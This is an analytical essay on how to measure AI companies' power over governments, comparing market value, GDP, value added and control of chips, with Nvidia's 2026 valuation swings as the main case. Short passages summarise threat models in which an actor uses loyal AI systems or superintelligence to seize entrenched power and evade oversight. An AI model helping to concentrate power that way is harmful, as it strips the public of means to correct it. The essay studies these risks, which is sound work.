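# Measuring the Real-World Power of AI Companies Beyond Their Stock Valuations

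## What power over a government is and how it can be measured

News organisations often convey the size of artificial intelligence (AI) companies by comparing a company's market value, which is its share price times its number of shares, with a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value that all producers in the country add in one year. For example, *Anthropic vola in Borsa vale 1.500 miliardi di dollari* (1 December 2026), from the Italian news site Zazoom, valued Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, at $1.5 trillion and ranked it above the Netherlands and Indonesia.

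Writers who compare companies' market values with countries' GDPs tend to defend the comparison modestly. When the market value of the chip designer Nvidia passed Germany's GDP in May, Yanatma (2026), in *Nvidia surpasses Germany*, acknowledged that the two figures measure different things and kept the comparison as an illustration of scale. Star-Telegram's *Nvidia is now worth more than every economy except two* (2026) offered it in a "loose, emotional sense of scale". Many readers probably draw a stronger conclusion, that a company as big as a country can stand up to one. Checking that claim requires a definition of power, an account of what a powerful company could do to a government, and indicators, which are observable things used to estimate power because nobody can observe it directly.

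### The companies and their ties to one another

Three kinds of company do most of the work of building AI. Chip companies design the processors that AI models run on. Nvidia dominates this business, with 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs's July 2026 essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Cloud providers fill data centres with those chips and rent out the capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable models.

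These companies depend on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Nvidia's chips to train and run their models, though Anthropic also uses chips designed by Amazon and Google. Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion, about 60% of the market value in the Italian headline. Suppliers also invest in their customers. Lubello (2026), in *La Anthropic in borsa tra miliardi e promesse*, names Nvidia and Google among the investors who may put another $26 billion into Anthropic through a private sale of shares. Google also competes with Anthropic, because it trains its own Gemini models.

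These ties make it harder to tell whose power a measurement reflects. A developer's power over a ministry may depend on data centres owned by a cloud provider, and a government that cannot influence the developer may still be able to influence its supplier.

### Definitions of power

In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber described power as the likelihood that someone in a social relationship will get their way even when others resist. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave a more workable definition in 1957, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

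Weber's definition is about a likelihood, so a company can have power that it never uses. Dahl's requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. If a regulator shelves a rule because it has no staff to enforce it, a company that lobbied against the rule has not shown any power over the regulator, even if its lobbyists claim credit.

Dahl also broke the relationship into parts, which an invented case helps to show. Suppose a frontier developer sells its model to a country's tax authority. A regulator in the same country proposes giving inspectors ninety days to test each new model before release, and the developer wants the rule dropped.

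- The bases of the company's power are the resources it could draw on: its cash, the tax authority's reliance on its model, and engineers who understand the model better than the inspectors do.
- The means are what it does with those resources. It might hire lobbyists, sue, offer voluntary tests in place of the rule, or threaten to withdraw the model from the country.
- The scope is the range of the regulator's decisions that the company can affect. Testing rules may fall inside it and privacy fines outside.
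- The degree is how far the company shifts the odds of a given decision.
- The costs, which the economist John Harsanyi added in 1962, fall on both sides. The company pays lawyers, and it loses a market if it carries out its threat. The regulator gives up a chance to catch a dangerous model if it yields. If it stands firm, the tax authority may spend a year moving to another supplier.

Dahl wrote the degree as a difference between two probabilities:

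degree = P(regulator drops the rule, given that the company acts) − P(regulator drops the rule, given that it does not)

If a regulator would drop a rule with probability 0.2 without a company's campaign and 0.5 with it, the degree of the company's power over that decision is 0.3. This is hard to measure because an observer sees what happens either with the campaign or without it, never both. Researchers have to estimate the probability without the campaign from similar rules that similar companies left alone, and there are few of those in AI policy.

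On this account, money is only a base of power, and market value is not money the company holds. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling new shares in its November stock market listing, a little over a twentieth of its initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. The rest is what its owners' shares would fetch, though a high share price does make it cheaper to raise more cash later. Even the $81 billion can influence an official only after the company turns it into means that can sway that official, such as a lobbying campaign, a lawsuit or a data centre that a region wants badly.

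China is the clearest case of companies with large bases of power but little power over the state. The political scientist Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations (an American think tank), that the interests of Chinese technology firms and the state do not always overlap, but that there is little question the Communist Party is in command. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but it shows that one cannot judge a company's power from its balance sheet without knowing which government it faces.

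The same holds outside China. Segal thinks AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models during a dispute over taxation or content moderation. A company that made that threat against the United States would be threatening its home market and the authority that can revoke its export licences. A company can therefore have a lot of power over one government and hardly any over another, so the designer of a composite index, which combines several indicators into one score, must first decide whose resistance the score measures.

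The example so far has involved an open conflict. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a "second face" of power, in which A keeps an issue off the agenda so that B never gets to decide it. In 1974 the political theorist Steven Lukes added a third, in which A shapes what B wants, so no conflict arises. Both are plausible in AI policy. Segal observes that the leading developers understand their technology better than regulators do, and a regulator who learns about a model's risks mainly from its developers may come to see those risks as they do.

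Structural power is close to the second face of power. It is the influence a company has without asking for anything, because governments need the investment, jobs, taxes or services it provides. Segal, for example, recommends that Washington have strong relations with the AI firms and regulate in a way that supports innovation, and warns that overstepping would slow innovation and put other countries off American AI. This advice may well be sound, but a government that follows it will hold back from some rules before any company has objected, and counting lobbying meetings would not reveal this.

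### Capacity to resist oversight

Power over a government could mean many things, including the ability to win subsidies or steer foreign policy. The capacity to resist oversight is narrower, easier to define and more important for safety. Oversight here means the rules, inspections, orders and penalties that public authorities use to direct or check a company. A company's capacity to resist it is how far the company can prevent, weaken, delay or defy an authority's demand without suffering consequences it cannot bear.

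In the invented case, the developer could prevent the testing rule by persuading ministers not to propose it or legislators to vote it down. It could let the rule pass but weaken it, so that inspectors get thirty days instead of ninety, or so that the rule covers only models so large that few developers build them. Once the rule is in force, the developer could delay or evade compliance by asking for extensions, appealing each decision, handing over incomplete documents, or releasing the new model as an "update", which the rule does not mention. Or it could openly defy the regulator by releasing the model untested and paying the fine.

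The most visible of these options are a poor guide to a company's power. Open defiance makes headlines, but it usually does the company the most harm and often comes after quieter efforts have failed. A company that prevents a policy may leave no public trace, only a draft in a ministry's files. A researcher who collects only public confrontations will therefore tend to overrate companies that defy governments openly and underrate those that get their way quietly.

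The phrase "at a cost it can bear" also matters, because almost any company can ignore one order. If the company loses its licence to operate as a result, the episode is evidence of weakness. This is not so when the company is fined and can treat the fine as a business expense. Financial size does count here, because the same fine would ruin a small developer and be negligible for a large one.

A company can resist a government in this sense without doing wrong. Lobbying and appeals are lawful, and a company may be right to refuse an unlawful or abusive order. Because the same capacity allows both legitimate and wrongful resistance, a high score does not establish whether the company is dangerous.

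### Why it matters for AI risk

Concern about AI companies goes beyond the usual complaint about the influence of big business. Stead and Hobbs define power, after Weber, as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They describe an extreme case in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and that power becomes entrenched so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

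Their definition requires three things. AI has to help an actor acquire power, for example through exclusive access to the best models or to the hardware. The actor has to use that power to disempower a majority, whether politically, economically, militarily or by controlling what people know. The result also has to become entrenched. One economic route they describe applies directly to companies. An actor that controls compute, models or AI services on which governments and critical systems depend could use that position to dictate terms and resist governance.

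Some of their mechanisms of entrenchment already exist in weak form. One is technological dependency, in which societies come to rely on AI systems for which no alternatives remain. Another is what they call unitary leadership. Heads of state and company chiefs have always needed other people, including boards and senior executives, to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. A leader with loyal AI systems might need them less. Lubello reports that Anthropic's founders secured their control of the company as it went public, and raises doubts about that concentration of power. Founder control is common among technology companies and far from the extreme scenario, but it removes one group that might otherwise object, the outside shareholders.

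Oversight matters here because of the condition that nobody can contest or reverse the outcome. Inspections, court orders and penalties are ordinary ways for a society to contest what a company does. If a company can easily defeat them, society loses one way to correct a mistake, whether that is an unsafe model or a grab for power. Stead and Hobbs offer a framework but do not estimate how likely any of this is. They suggest that researchers could assess likelihood from historical cases and current trends. Indicators of companies' capacity to resist oversight would track one such trend.

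Segal approaches the same problem from the side of the state. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025. These sums are again bases of power, and are better evidence of who builds the technology than of who wins a dispute. Segal argues more directly that firms could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt or constrain regulation, and that AI firms and the American state currently lack a productive and predictable balance, as the conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons showed. If developers built superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, Segal thinks they could use it to seize power.

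That conflict also shows that the danger can come from either side. One of Stead and Hobbs's scenarios is a government that combines AI with its security apparatus to repress its own citizens, and a company able to refuse would then be a safeguard. People need to know how large companies' capacity to resist governments is, and whether it is growing faster than the public's ability to check it, even if they don't want that capacity to be zero.

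### Three tests for an indicator

A good indicator of this capacity should meet three requirements. The first is that people outside the company can observe it regularly, using the same definition for every company. Market value meets this requirement well for listed companies, because the stock exchange reprices them all day. A private company's value comes only from its latest funding round and may be many months old. Some quantities that are closer to power, such as how long a ministry would need to replace its AI supplier, are much harder to observe, because often even the ministry has not worked them out.

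An indicator of power should also change only when power does, and market value often changes for other reasons. Anthropic priced its shares at $1.5 trillion in total on 19 November. According to Marketplace, the company was worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon that day and about $1.75 trillion by the close. Its influence over any government is unlikely to have grown by a third that morning. Nvidia was close to $6 trillion on 6 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026), but was worth $3.6 trillion by 19 November, after a scandal and the resignation of its chief executive. Some of that fall may reflect a real loss of political standing, but customers who had built their data centres around Nvidia's chips could not have switched in six weeks. Market value may also stay the same when power grows, for example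 when a government becomes more dependent on a company by moving its tax records onto that company's systems.

The most demanding requirement is that the indicator predicts outcomes. Companies that score higher should more often prevent, weaken, delay or survive government demands, and the scores should be recorded before each confrontation begins. Otherwise it is too easy to look at a company that won and find the resource that explains it. Such a test is limited because there are few serious confrontations between governments and AI companies, so one or two surprising cases can overturn a pattern. The sample also leaves out rules that officials never proposed because they expected to lose, which is where the most powerful companies would have won most easily.

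## Market value, GDP and the size of AI companies

Comparing Nvidia's market value with Germany's GDP sets the price of a company against a country's yearly income. Both figures are in dollars, but they cover different periods and count different people's earnings.

### A price beside a year's income

Economists call market value a stock, meaning an amount at a point in time, and GDP a flow, meaning an amount that builds up over a period. Comparing a company's market value with a country's GDP is like comparing the value of a family's $400,000 house with a neighbour's income of $80,000 a year. The house is worth five times that income, but this doesn't make the family five times as rich as the neighbour.

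The result of such a comparison also depends on the period over which GDP is measured. Germany's GDP is a little over $5 trillion a year, and Nvidia's market value was somewhat higher than that at its peak in October. Nvidia would have looked more than four times as big as Germany using quarterly GDP and about a tenth as big using GDP for a decade.

A company's market value can instead be compared with national wealth, since both are measured at a point in time, whereas GDP is measured over a year. National wealth includes a country's land, buildings, machines and net claims on foreigners, and in rich countries it is usually several times annual GDP. At four times GDP, Germany's wealth would be over $20 trillion, at least six times Nvidia's market value in early December.

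Market value also leaves out most of the people whose income GDP includes. GDP adds up wages, profits and the money producers set aside for worn-out equipment, while a share is a claim only on profits. Suppose two companies each add $100 million of value a year, and so contribute equally to GDP. One pays its thousands of nurses $90 million and keeps $10 million as profit, while the other pays a few hundred engineers $20 million and keeps $80 million. If investors pay $20 for each dollar of yearly profit, the nursing company is worth $200 million and the engineering company $1.6 billion. A minister worried about jobs might well care more about the nursing company.

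### How expected profits become a price

Investors pay mostly for profits that a company has not yet made. A standard textbook formula, usually credited to the economist Myron Gordon, shows how this works. Suppose a company will make a profit of 100 next year, that the profit will grow at a rate g every year after that, and that the owners receive all of it. Investors could earn a return r on other investments of similar risk, so a profit of 100 due in a year is worth 100/(1 + r) to them today. The profit of the year after is worth 100(1 + g)/(1 + r)². Adding up the endless series gives

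value = profit / (r − g)

provided that r is larger than g.

If investors require a return of 9% and expect growth of 5%, the gap r − g is 4% and the company is worth 2,500. If they lower their growth forecast to 4%, the gap widens to 5% and the company is worth 2,000. It loses a fifth of its market value although its profit, staff, customers and products have not changed. The same fall would occur if investors still expected 5% growth but began to require a return of 10%.

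In the case with a 9% discount rate and 5% growth, about 69% of the 2,500 comes from profits more than ten years away. Most of the market value therefore has little to do with the company as it is now, which is what matters to a regulator who wants to inspect a model next month.

The required return also changes for reasons unrelated to the company. In the days around when Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November, the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds rose from 4.98% to 5.1%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). If investors had added that 0.12 of a percentage point to the return they required, the value of the company in the example would have fallen from 2,000 to about 1,950. For a company worth $4 trillion, the same proportional loss is more than $90 billion.

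The formula is too simple to price a real technology company. It uses one growth rate forever, but a company whose sales double in a year cannot keep that up. Analysts therefore forecast fast growth for some years and slower growth afterwards. The formula is still useful for working out the expectations behind a market value.

### Nvidia's market value in 2026

Nvidia is a good test of the formula because its share price and its business moved in opposite directions. On 13 May it became the first company worth $5.5 trillion (Farhath, *NVDA Becomes First Company To Hit $5.5 Trillion Market Cap*, 2026). Apple overtook it in July (Reuters, *Apple Unseats Nvidia To Become World's Most Valuable Company*, 2026) and again at the end of October, after Nvidia had reached a new peak (The Straits Times, *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company*, 2026).

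Nvidia had lost $1.57 trillion in market value from that peak by 9 November, according to IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026). Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and Hong's *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (2026) described a rise in market value from roughly $3 trillion to about $4 trillion in one trading day. Most of that gain was gone by 4 December, according to the latest figure in the table, from *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

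| Date in 2026 | Nvidia's market value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May, during trading | $5.5 trillion | Farhath |
| 17 July, during trading | $4.86 trillion | Reuters |
| Early October, at the peak share price | $5.88 trillion | IANS |
| 30 October, close | $4.93 trillion | The Straits Times |
| 9 November, close | $4.31 trillion | IANS |
| 20 November, close | about $3 trillion | Hong |
| 23 November, during trading | about $4 trillion | Hong |
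| 4 December, during trading | $3.30 trillion | 每日经济新闻 |

Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $81.6 billion in the results that TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia posts record revenue of $81bn thanks to AI chip boom* (2026) covered in May. It then rose to $96.2 billion, and to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Nvidia's results. From mid-May to early December, Nvidia's market value fell by 40% while its quarterly revenue rose by 42%. Nvidia published the $115.8 billion figure on 17 November, and its shares fell by nearly 23% that week, as Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) reported.

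The formula shows how large this change in expectations was. Nvidia's net profit in the October quarter was $65.3 billion, or $261 billion at a yearly rate. At the peak value of $5.88 trillion, that profit implies a gap of about 4.4% between required return and expected growth. At $3 trillion, it implies a gap of about 8.7%. Because profit is the same in both calculations, the whole difference comes from investors' beliefs about the future and their willingness to take risk.

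Investors may have had good reasons to worry. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026), a Reuters report, mentioned doubts about whether spending on data centres would earn an adequate return, and an expectation that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would strengthen opposition to building them. Associated Press added high interest rates, which make it harder to borrow for construction. Each of these worries lowers g or raises r. Nvidia had at least as much money in November as in October, but if the pessimists are right, it will have less in a few years than investors expected in October.

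Some of the movement was also value shifting between companies. On the day Huang resigned, shares of the rival chip companies AMD and Broadcom each rose by more than 5%, and a portfolio manager told Xinhua that customers would switch if Nvidia's chips stopped being the best. Investors were betting on which company would sell the chips and did not doubt the demand for them. A share price can therefore give some information about how replaceable a company is, though that information is hard to separate from everything else that affects the price.

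The scandal may have damaged Nvidia's political standing too. Hong listed investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the FBI, California's attorney general and committees of Congress. The investor commentary *Erneut zieht Nvidia den NASDAQ mit nach unten* (2026) reports that senators of both parties gave Huang a rough hearing in the Banking Committee on 3 December. But President Trump had campaigned publicly for Huang's return. So Nvidia may have lost influence in Congress while keeping it in the White House, and its share price cannot show these effects separately.

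Expected regulation also makes market value harder to interpret. When investors sell because they think a new Congress will regulate AI more strictly, they are predicting that the companies will lose some political fights over regulation. A high market value can likewise include a belief that governments will leave a company alone. Market value therefore partly reflects investors' guess about a company's capacity to resist oversight, but nobody can work out that guess from the total.

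### Sales, value added and the hundred largest economies

Before the AI boom, writers who compared companies with countries mostly used sales. In 2000 Sarah Anderson and John Cavanagh of the Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank, counted 51 corporations and 49 countries among the world's 100 largest economies. The movement against globalisation often cited the figure. Sales are at least a yearly flow, like GDP, so this comparison avoids the worst fault of using market value.

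*How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?* (De Grauwe and Camerman, 2002) points out that adding up companies' sales counts the same goods several times. Its example follows steel wire from Bethlehem Steel to the tyre maker Bridgestone and on to Ford. If, to use invented numbers, the wire sells for 20, the tyres for 60 and the car for 200, the three companies' sales add up to 280, although the final buyer has received a car worth 200. The wire has been counted three times. Statisticians avoid this by counting only value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Here that is 20 for the steel company, 40 for the tyre maker and 140 for Ford, which adds up to 200.

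De Grauwe and Camerman needed each company's value added to measure companies in the same way as countries, but few annual accounts report it. They calculated it as the sum of pay, depreciation and pre-tax profit for five of the ten largest corporations in 2000. Value added was 22.8% of sales at General Motors, 27.5% at Ford, 27.4% at DaimlerChrysler, 24.3% at Shell and 22.6% at BP, an average of 24.9%. They applied a ratio of about 25% to the other industrial companies and 35% to service companies, where the data were poorer and the variation wider.

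The number of corporations among the 100 largest economies fell from 51 to 37. Only two made the top 50, Walmart in 44th place with $67.7 billion and Exxon in 48th with $52.6 billion. The ranking understates how much larger the top countries are. The combined value added of the 50 largest corporations equaled 4.5% of the combined GDP of the 50 largest countries. The US economy was about 146 times the size of Walmart according to the source's table, though the accompanying text gives the ratio to the largest corporation as 200.

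The authors admitted that flat ratios were crude. The ranking includes six Japanese trading houses, including Mitsubishi and Mitsui, which resold other companies' goods on thin margins and cannot have added value close to 35% of their sales. It also places Enron 77th, with $25.2 billion. Enron had booked the full value of its energy trades as revenue, and it had filed for bankruptcy the month before the paper appeared. These errors make the companies look bigger than they were, so the true number of companies in the top 100 was probably below 37.

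De Grauwe and Camerman also tested the claim that companies were growing faster than countries. Between 1980 and 2000, the sales of the 50 largest industrial corporations grew slightly more slowly than world GDP. They used sales here because they had no value-added figures for 1980, and they assumed that sales and value added grew at similar rates.

They wrote that size and power go together, but that the correlation is "far from perfect". They defined economic power as the ability to charge more than marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. That ability depends on how easily customers can find a substitute and how many competitors there are. Political power was harder to measure, so they looked at how long companies stayed at the top, reasoning that a company needs time to build political networks. About half of the largest industrial companies of 1980 had dropped off the list by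 2000. They concluded that there was little evidence that corporate power had grown.

The evidence on turnover is a reason to doubt that Ford or Exxon in particular was becoming entrenched. It does not show whether large companies as a group were gaining influence over governments, since a newcomer may inherit the same lobbyists and favourable rules. The indicator also rests on the idea that influence builds up slowly through contacts, but a company whose product a government urgently needs might gain influence much faster.

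### Nvidia measured by value added

The same method gives outsiders only a range for Nvidia, because the company's quarterly results do not include total pay. The lower end is operating income, which was $77.5 billion in the October quarter. Value added must be higher because it includes staff pay and the write-down of equipment, which operating income excludes. The upper end is gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of making the products. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion, which gives a gross profit of about $87 billion.

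The low and high estimates of Nvidia's value added differ by $9.2 billion of operating expenses. Most of that is probably pay for engineers and other staff, which counts toward value added, and some is payments to outside suppliers, which do not. The true figure could be slightly above the high estimate, because the direct cost of the chips also includes some of Nvidia's own staff pay and depreciation. At a yearly rate, the range is $310 billion to $350 billion, which is about 6% of Germany's GDP and close to the size of Finland's economy.

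Multiplying one quarter by four overstates Nvidia's size relative to a country's GDP, because GDP covers a completed year and Nvidia's sales were growing by about a fifth every quarter. Its revenue over the previous four quarters was roughly $362 billion, compared with $463 billion at the latest quarter's annual rate. At the same margins, value added over those four quarters was around $240 billion to $270 billion, or about 5% of Germany's GDP. If growth continues, the higher range based on the latest quarter will soon be too low.

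Nvidia's market value also changed sharply relative to its value added. On 12 November its shares fell by as much as 14% at the opening but closed only 4.3% down. The recovery from the low to the close was worth around $400 billion, more than the company's value added in a year. On 23 November its market value rose by a record $952 billion, according to THISDAYLIVE's *Nvidia Stocks Surge over 30%, Gains Record $952bn* (2026). That is about three years of value added at the current rate.

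Correcting for double counting matters much less for Nvidia than it did for the companies of 2000. Nvidia's value added is between 67% and 75% of its sales, compared with an average of 25% for the carmakers and oil companies. Comparing sales with a country's GDP overstated Ford's size almost fourfold, but it overstates Nvidia's by only a third to a half. Applying the old 25% ratio would put Nvidia's value added at about $116 billion a year, roughly a third of the right figure.

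The reason is that Nvidia designs chips, pays TSMC and other suppliers to produce them, and sells them for about four times what they cost it. By De Grauwe and Camerman's own definition, a price so far above the cost of one more chip is a sign of economic power. The sign is imperfect because a chip designer must also recover large research costs, which are not part of the cost of each chip. But research cannot explain most of the margin, since all operating expenses total 8% of revenue.

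The 2002 finding that companies are small next to countries therefore still holds, though the gap has narrowed. Walmart's value added in 2000 was about 0.7% of American GDP, and Nvidia's, at the current yearly rate, is about 1%. The share at the top of the ranking has grown, but by far less than headlines suggest.

Value added works out very differently for the three kinds of AI company. A cloud provider owns buildings full of expensive chips that wear out or become outdated, so its depreciation is large, and depreciation counts towards value added. A frontier developer rents much of its computing power, and that rent becomes the value added of the cloud provider and, through the cloud provider's purchases, of Nvidia. If a developer sold $100 of services, paid $70 for compute and other supplies and spent $50 on staff, it would lose $20 and have value added of $30. With a bigger compute bill,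 its value added could be negative.

Measured by value added, a developer with a market value of over a trillion dollars might rank below a supermarket chain. That ranking would be right as an estimate of the developer's contribution to output, but it could badly understate its power, because a tax authority that runs on its model depends on it whether or not the model is profitable. Value added corrects the exaggeration in the headlines, but it does not measure who depends on whom.

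Adding up the market values of AI companies counts some value twice. Google and Nvidia own shares in companies they supply, including Anthropic, so their market values include part of the value of those companies.

Private companies' valuations can be inflated as well as out of date. The price investors pay in the latest funding round is applied to all the shares, although those investors buy only a few of them, often on better terms than other owners have. In a 2020 paper, the finance scholars Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev studied 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion and estimated that the reported figures were on average 48% above fair value. This was mainly because recent investors' shares often came with protections that ordinary shares lacked, such as the right to be paid first. A ranking that mixes listed and private AI companies therefore compares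 figures of different quality.

### Company revenue and government revenue

GDP is also an odd comparison for a company's resources, because no government controls it. Most of Germany's GDP belongs to German households and firms. In *States versus Corporations* (2017), the political scientists Milan Babic, Jan Fichtner and Eelke Heemskerk instead compared the revenues of companies with those of governments. Both are yearly sums received by an organisation with people in charge. About seventy of the hundred largest revenues belonged to companies. Babic, Fichtner and Heemskerk took this as a reason for scholars of international politics to study corporations as actors in their own right, alongside states.

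Comparing Nvidia's sales with German public revenue gives a larger ratio than comparing value added does. German public revenue is a little under half of GDP, or about $2.5 trillion. Nvidia's annualized sales of $463 billion are nearly a fifth of that. Its operating income, which excludes what it spends on suppliers and staff, is about an eighth.

Comparing company sales with government revenue, however, repeats the fault that De Grauwe and Camerman identified. A supermarket chain passes most of its revenue to its suppliers, so its sales are a poor measure of what its managers can spend. Governments also have commitments, such as pensions and salaries, but they pay these out of money they have already collected and could change them by law.

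Governments also get their money differently from companies, because taxpayers have to pay while customers can leave. A government can raise the tax rate, borrow against future taxes or, in many countries, create money. It also has powers that do not depend on revenue. For example, a court order to hand over documents costs very little to issue.

The comparison probably understates companies' power in one respect, because a company in a dispute over oversight usually faces a small agency rather than a whole government. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, runs on roughly $400 million a year. Nvidia earns that much operating income in about half a day. It can therefore afford more lawyers, experts and years of litigation than the commission, though this does not make it stronger, since the commission can call on courts and Congress. For predicting who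 can delay a rule, the agency's budget is likely to be a better yardstick than GDP or total government revenue.

### Whether a company could outgrow the world

All of these measurements describe companies as they are now. Some people who worry about AI and power are more concerned with where growth could lead, and they prefer to measure a company's income as a share of world output. World output is somewhat over $120 trillion a year, so 1% is at least $1.2 trillion, which is more than any company earns. Nvidia, at $310 billion to $350 billion, is below 0.3%, and even the largest retailers' total sales are below 1%.

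Nvidia's revenue rose by 103% in a year. If its value added doubled every year and world output stood still, Nvidia would pass 1% of world output within two years and half within eight. Chip sales alone cannot take it that far, because Nvidia's revenue is other companies' spending on data centres, and those companies can keep spending only while they or their investors expect customers to pay for AI services. Nvidia's share is therefore limited to the income that the whole AI industry can earn, less what the rest of the industry keeps.

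A more serious argument concerns growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. In 2025, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, made this kind of argument about countries. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy that starts out twice as large as another and grows at the same rate stays twice as large. But if AI systems can do most work, including research and building more AI systems, a larger economy could run more of them, improve its technology faster and so grow at a higher rate than a smaller one.

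Suppose that an economy's yearly growth rate is 5% multiplied by its size. An economy of size 2 then starts out growing at 10% a year, and an economy of size 1 at 5%. After five years the larger one has reached 4 and the smaller one 1.33, so the ratio between them has gone from two to three. After eight years they are at 10 and 1.67, a ratio of six. After nine years the ratio is eleven, and the larger economy has 92% of their combined output. It gained this share without attacking or sabotaging anyone, because its early lead in size kept producing faster growth.

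The argument is much harder to make for a company. In the toy case, whoever is already bigger has the advantage, and a company with 0.3% of world output is far smaller than the rest of the world. It could catch up only if its growth did not depend on its size the way everyone else's did, for example because it alone had AI systems that could replace skilled workers. It would also have to use those systems mainly for itself, because selling its best model to anyone who wanted it would also raise its customers' output, and most of the gain may go to them.

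The company would also need physical things, such as electricity, chips, land and factories, and would have to obtain them faster than their owners raised prices. Rivals would have to take long enough to copy its methods that its lead became decisive. The evidence that they would be this slow is mixed at best, since developers currently compete closely.

A company on its way to a tenth of world output would be the largest taxpayer, landowner and electricity user in its home country, and the government could tax it, break it up, license it or take control of it. The growth argument's most important assumption is that the government cannot or does not want to do any of these things. The argument therefore cannot show that a company would become able to resist oversight, because it presupposes that ability. It does give a reason to measure that ability early, before such growth begins. Income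 as a share of world output would be worth tracking for the same purpose, because it moves much less than share prices do and a jump from 0.3% to several per cent would be hard to dismiss.

### What a high market value buys

Market value is still useful because, unlike sales and value added, it determines how much ownership a company gives up when it raises money. If investors had valued Anthropic at $300 billion in November instead of $1.5 trillion, its existing owners would have given up more than a quarter of the company to raise $81 billion, instead of about a twentieth. A high valuation is therefore a base of power in Dahl's sense.

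This advantage matters far more to some companies than to others. A frontier developer with enormous commitments to its compute suppliers needs outside money, and a collapse in its valuation could force it to cancel data centres or accept conditions from investors. Nvidia, by contrast, returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the October quarter through dividends and share buybacks, and had authority to buy back another $227.3 billion. A lower share price makes those buybacks cheaper. Market value is thus a better indicator of power for a company short of cash than for one with plenty.

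Falls in market value can still spread to companies that do need funds. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out. When Nvidia's shares recovered on 23 November, CoreWeave's shares rose by 22.3%, according to the Associated Press. The software and cloud company Oracle gained 12.3% after announcing that it already had the funding for a large computing deal, the sort of announcement a company makes when investors have begun to doubt its funding.

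Companies can also use their shares to buy other companies and pay staff. A company worth $5.5 trillion can buy a $50 billion rival by issuing less than 1% in new shares, and engineers who expect the price to rise will accept shares in place of part of their salary. Buying a rival or hiring the best experts in a field can increase a company's power over a government by leaving the government with fewer alternatives and fewer people to advise it. But governments can block such purchases. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy the British chip designer Arm for $40 billion and abandoned the deal in 2022 because regulators in several places opposed it.

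The best evidence that market value itself influences a government is Huang's reinstatement. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman told investors that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to bring him back. Six days later the board unanimously reinstated him and acknowledged that it had received input from senior government officials, as Hong reported. Trump said he had persuaded the board. He also told CNBC that the stock market's reaction had "probably" contributed to his push for Huang's return, although he gave more weight to the long-term benefit of having Huang in charge, according to AsiaOne.

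If Trump's account is right, the president got the board of a company worth more than $3 trillion to do what it had just said it would not do, which fits Dahl's definition of power. But the fall in the company's share price had first helped persuade him to act. This influence resembles structural power, since the board never asked for his help. Officials have reason to worry about such a fall because so many voters have savings in these shares. However, a company cannot easily threaten officials with a fall in its shares, because its own owners would lose the most.

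A strategist quoted by Hong said it would be impossible to know how much the administration had intervened and how much shareholders had. Shareholders had lost enough money to pressure the board without the administration's involvement.

The board, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the FBI and congressional committees all continued their inquiries after the episode. On the day Nvidia gained nearly a trillion dollars, the California attorney general's office said Huang's return did not reduce the need to investigate what the company had told investors about its ties to China.

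## Control of chips, data centres and models

Control over the chips, buildings and software behind AI changes more slowly than a share price, because a chip factory takes years to build. Control may therefore be a better indicator of power than market value. People often infer that a company controlling something everyone needs can refuse to supply it, and that this ability lets the company stand up to a government.

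### From lithography machines to models

The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds these machines. It keeps some control after a sale because they need its engineers and spare parts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable the EUV machines at TSMC remotely. But ASML sells to only a handful of chipmakers, so refusing one would cost it a large part of its income. It also relies on the German company Zeiss for mirrors that nobody else can make.

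TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips and decides whose orders come first when its factories are full. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but Nvidia could not switch to them quickly because engineers have to rework a design for each manufacturer's process, which usually takes more than a year. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

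Nvidia's 83% share of AI chip sales gives it power over most buyers. It could refuse a small customer and lose little revenue. But four or five customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Refusing Microsoft or Amazon would therefore hurt Nvidia badly. Google and Amazon could also use their own chips instead.

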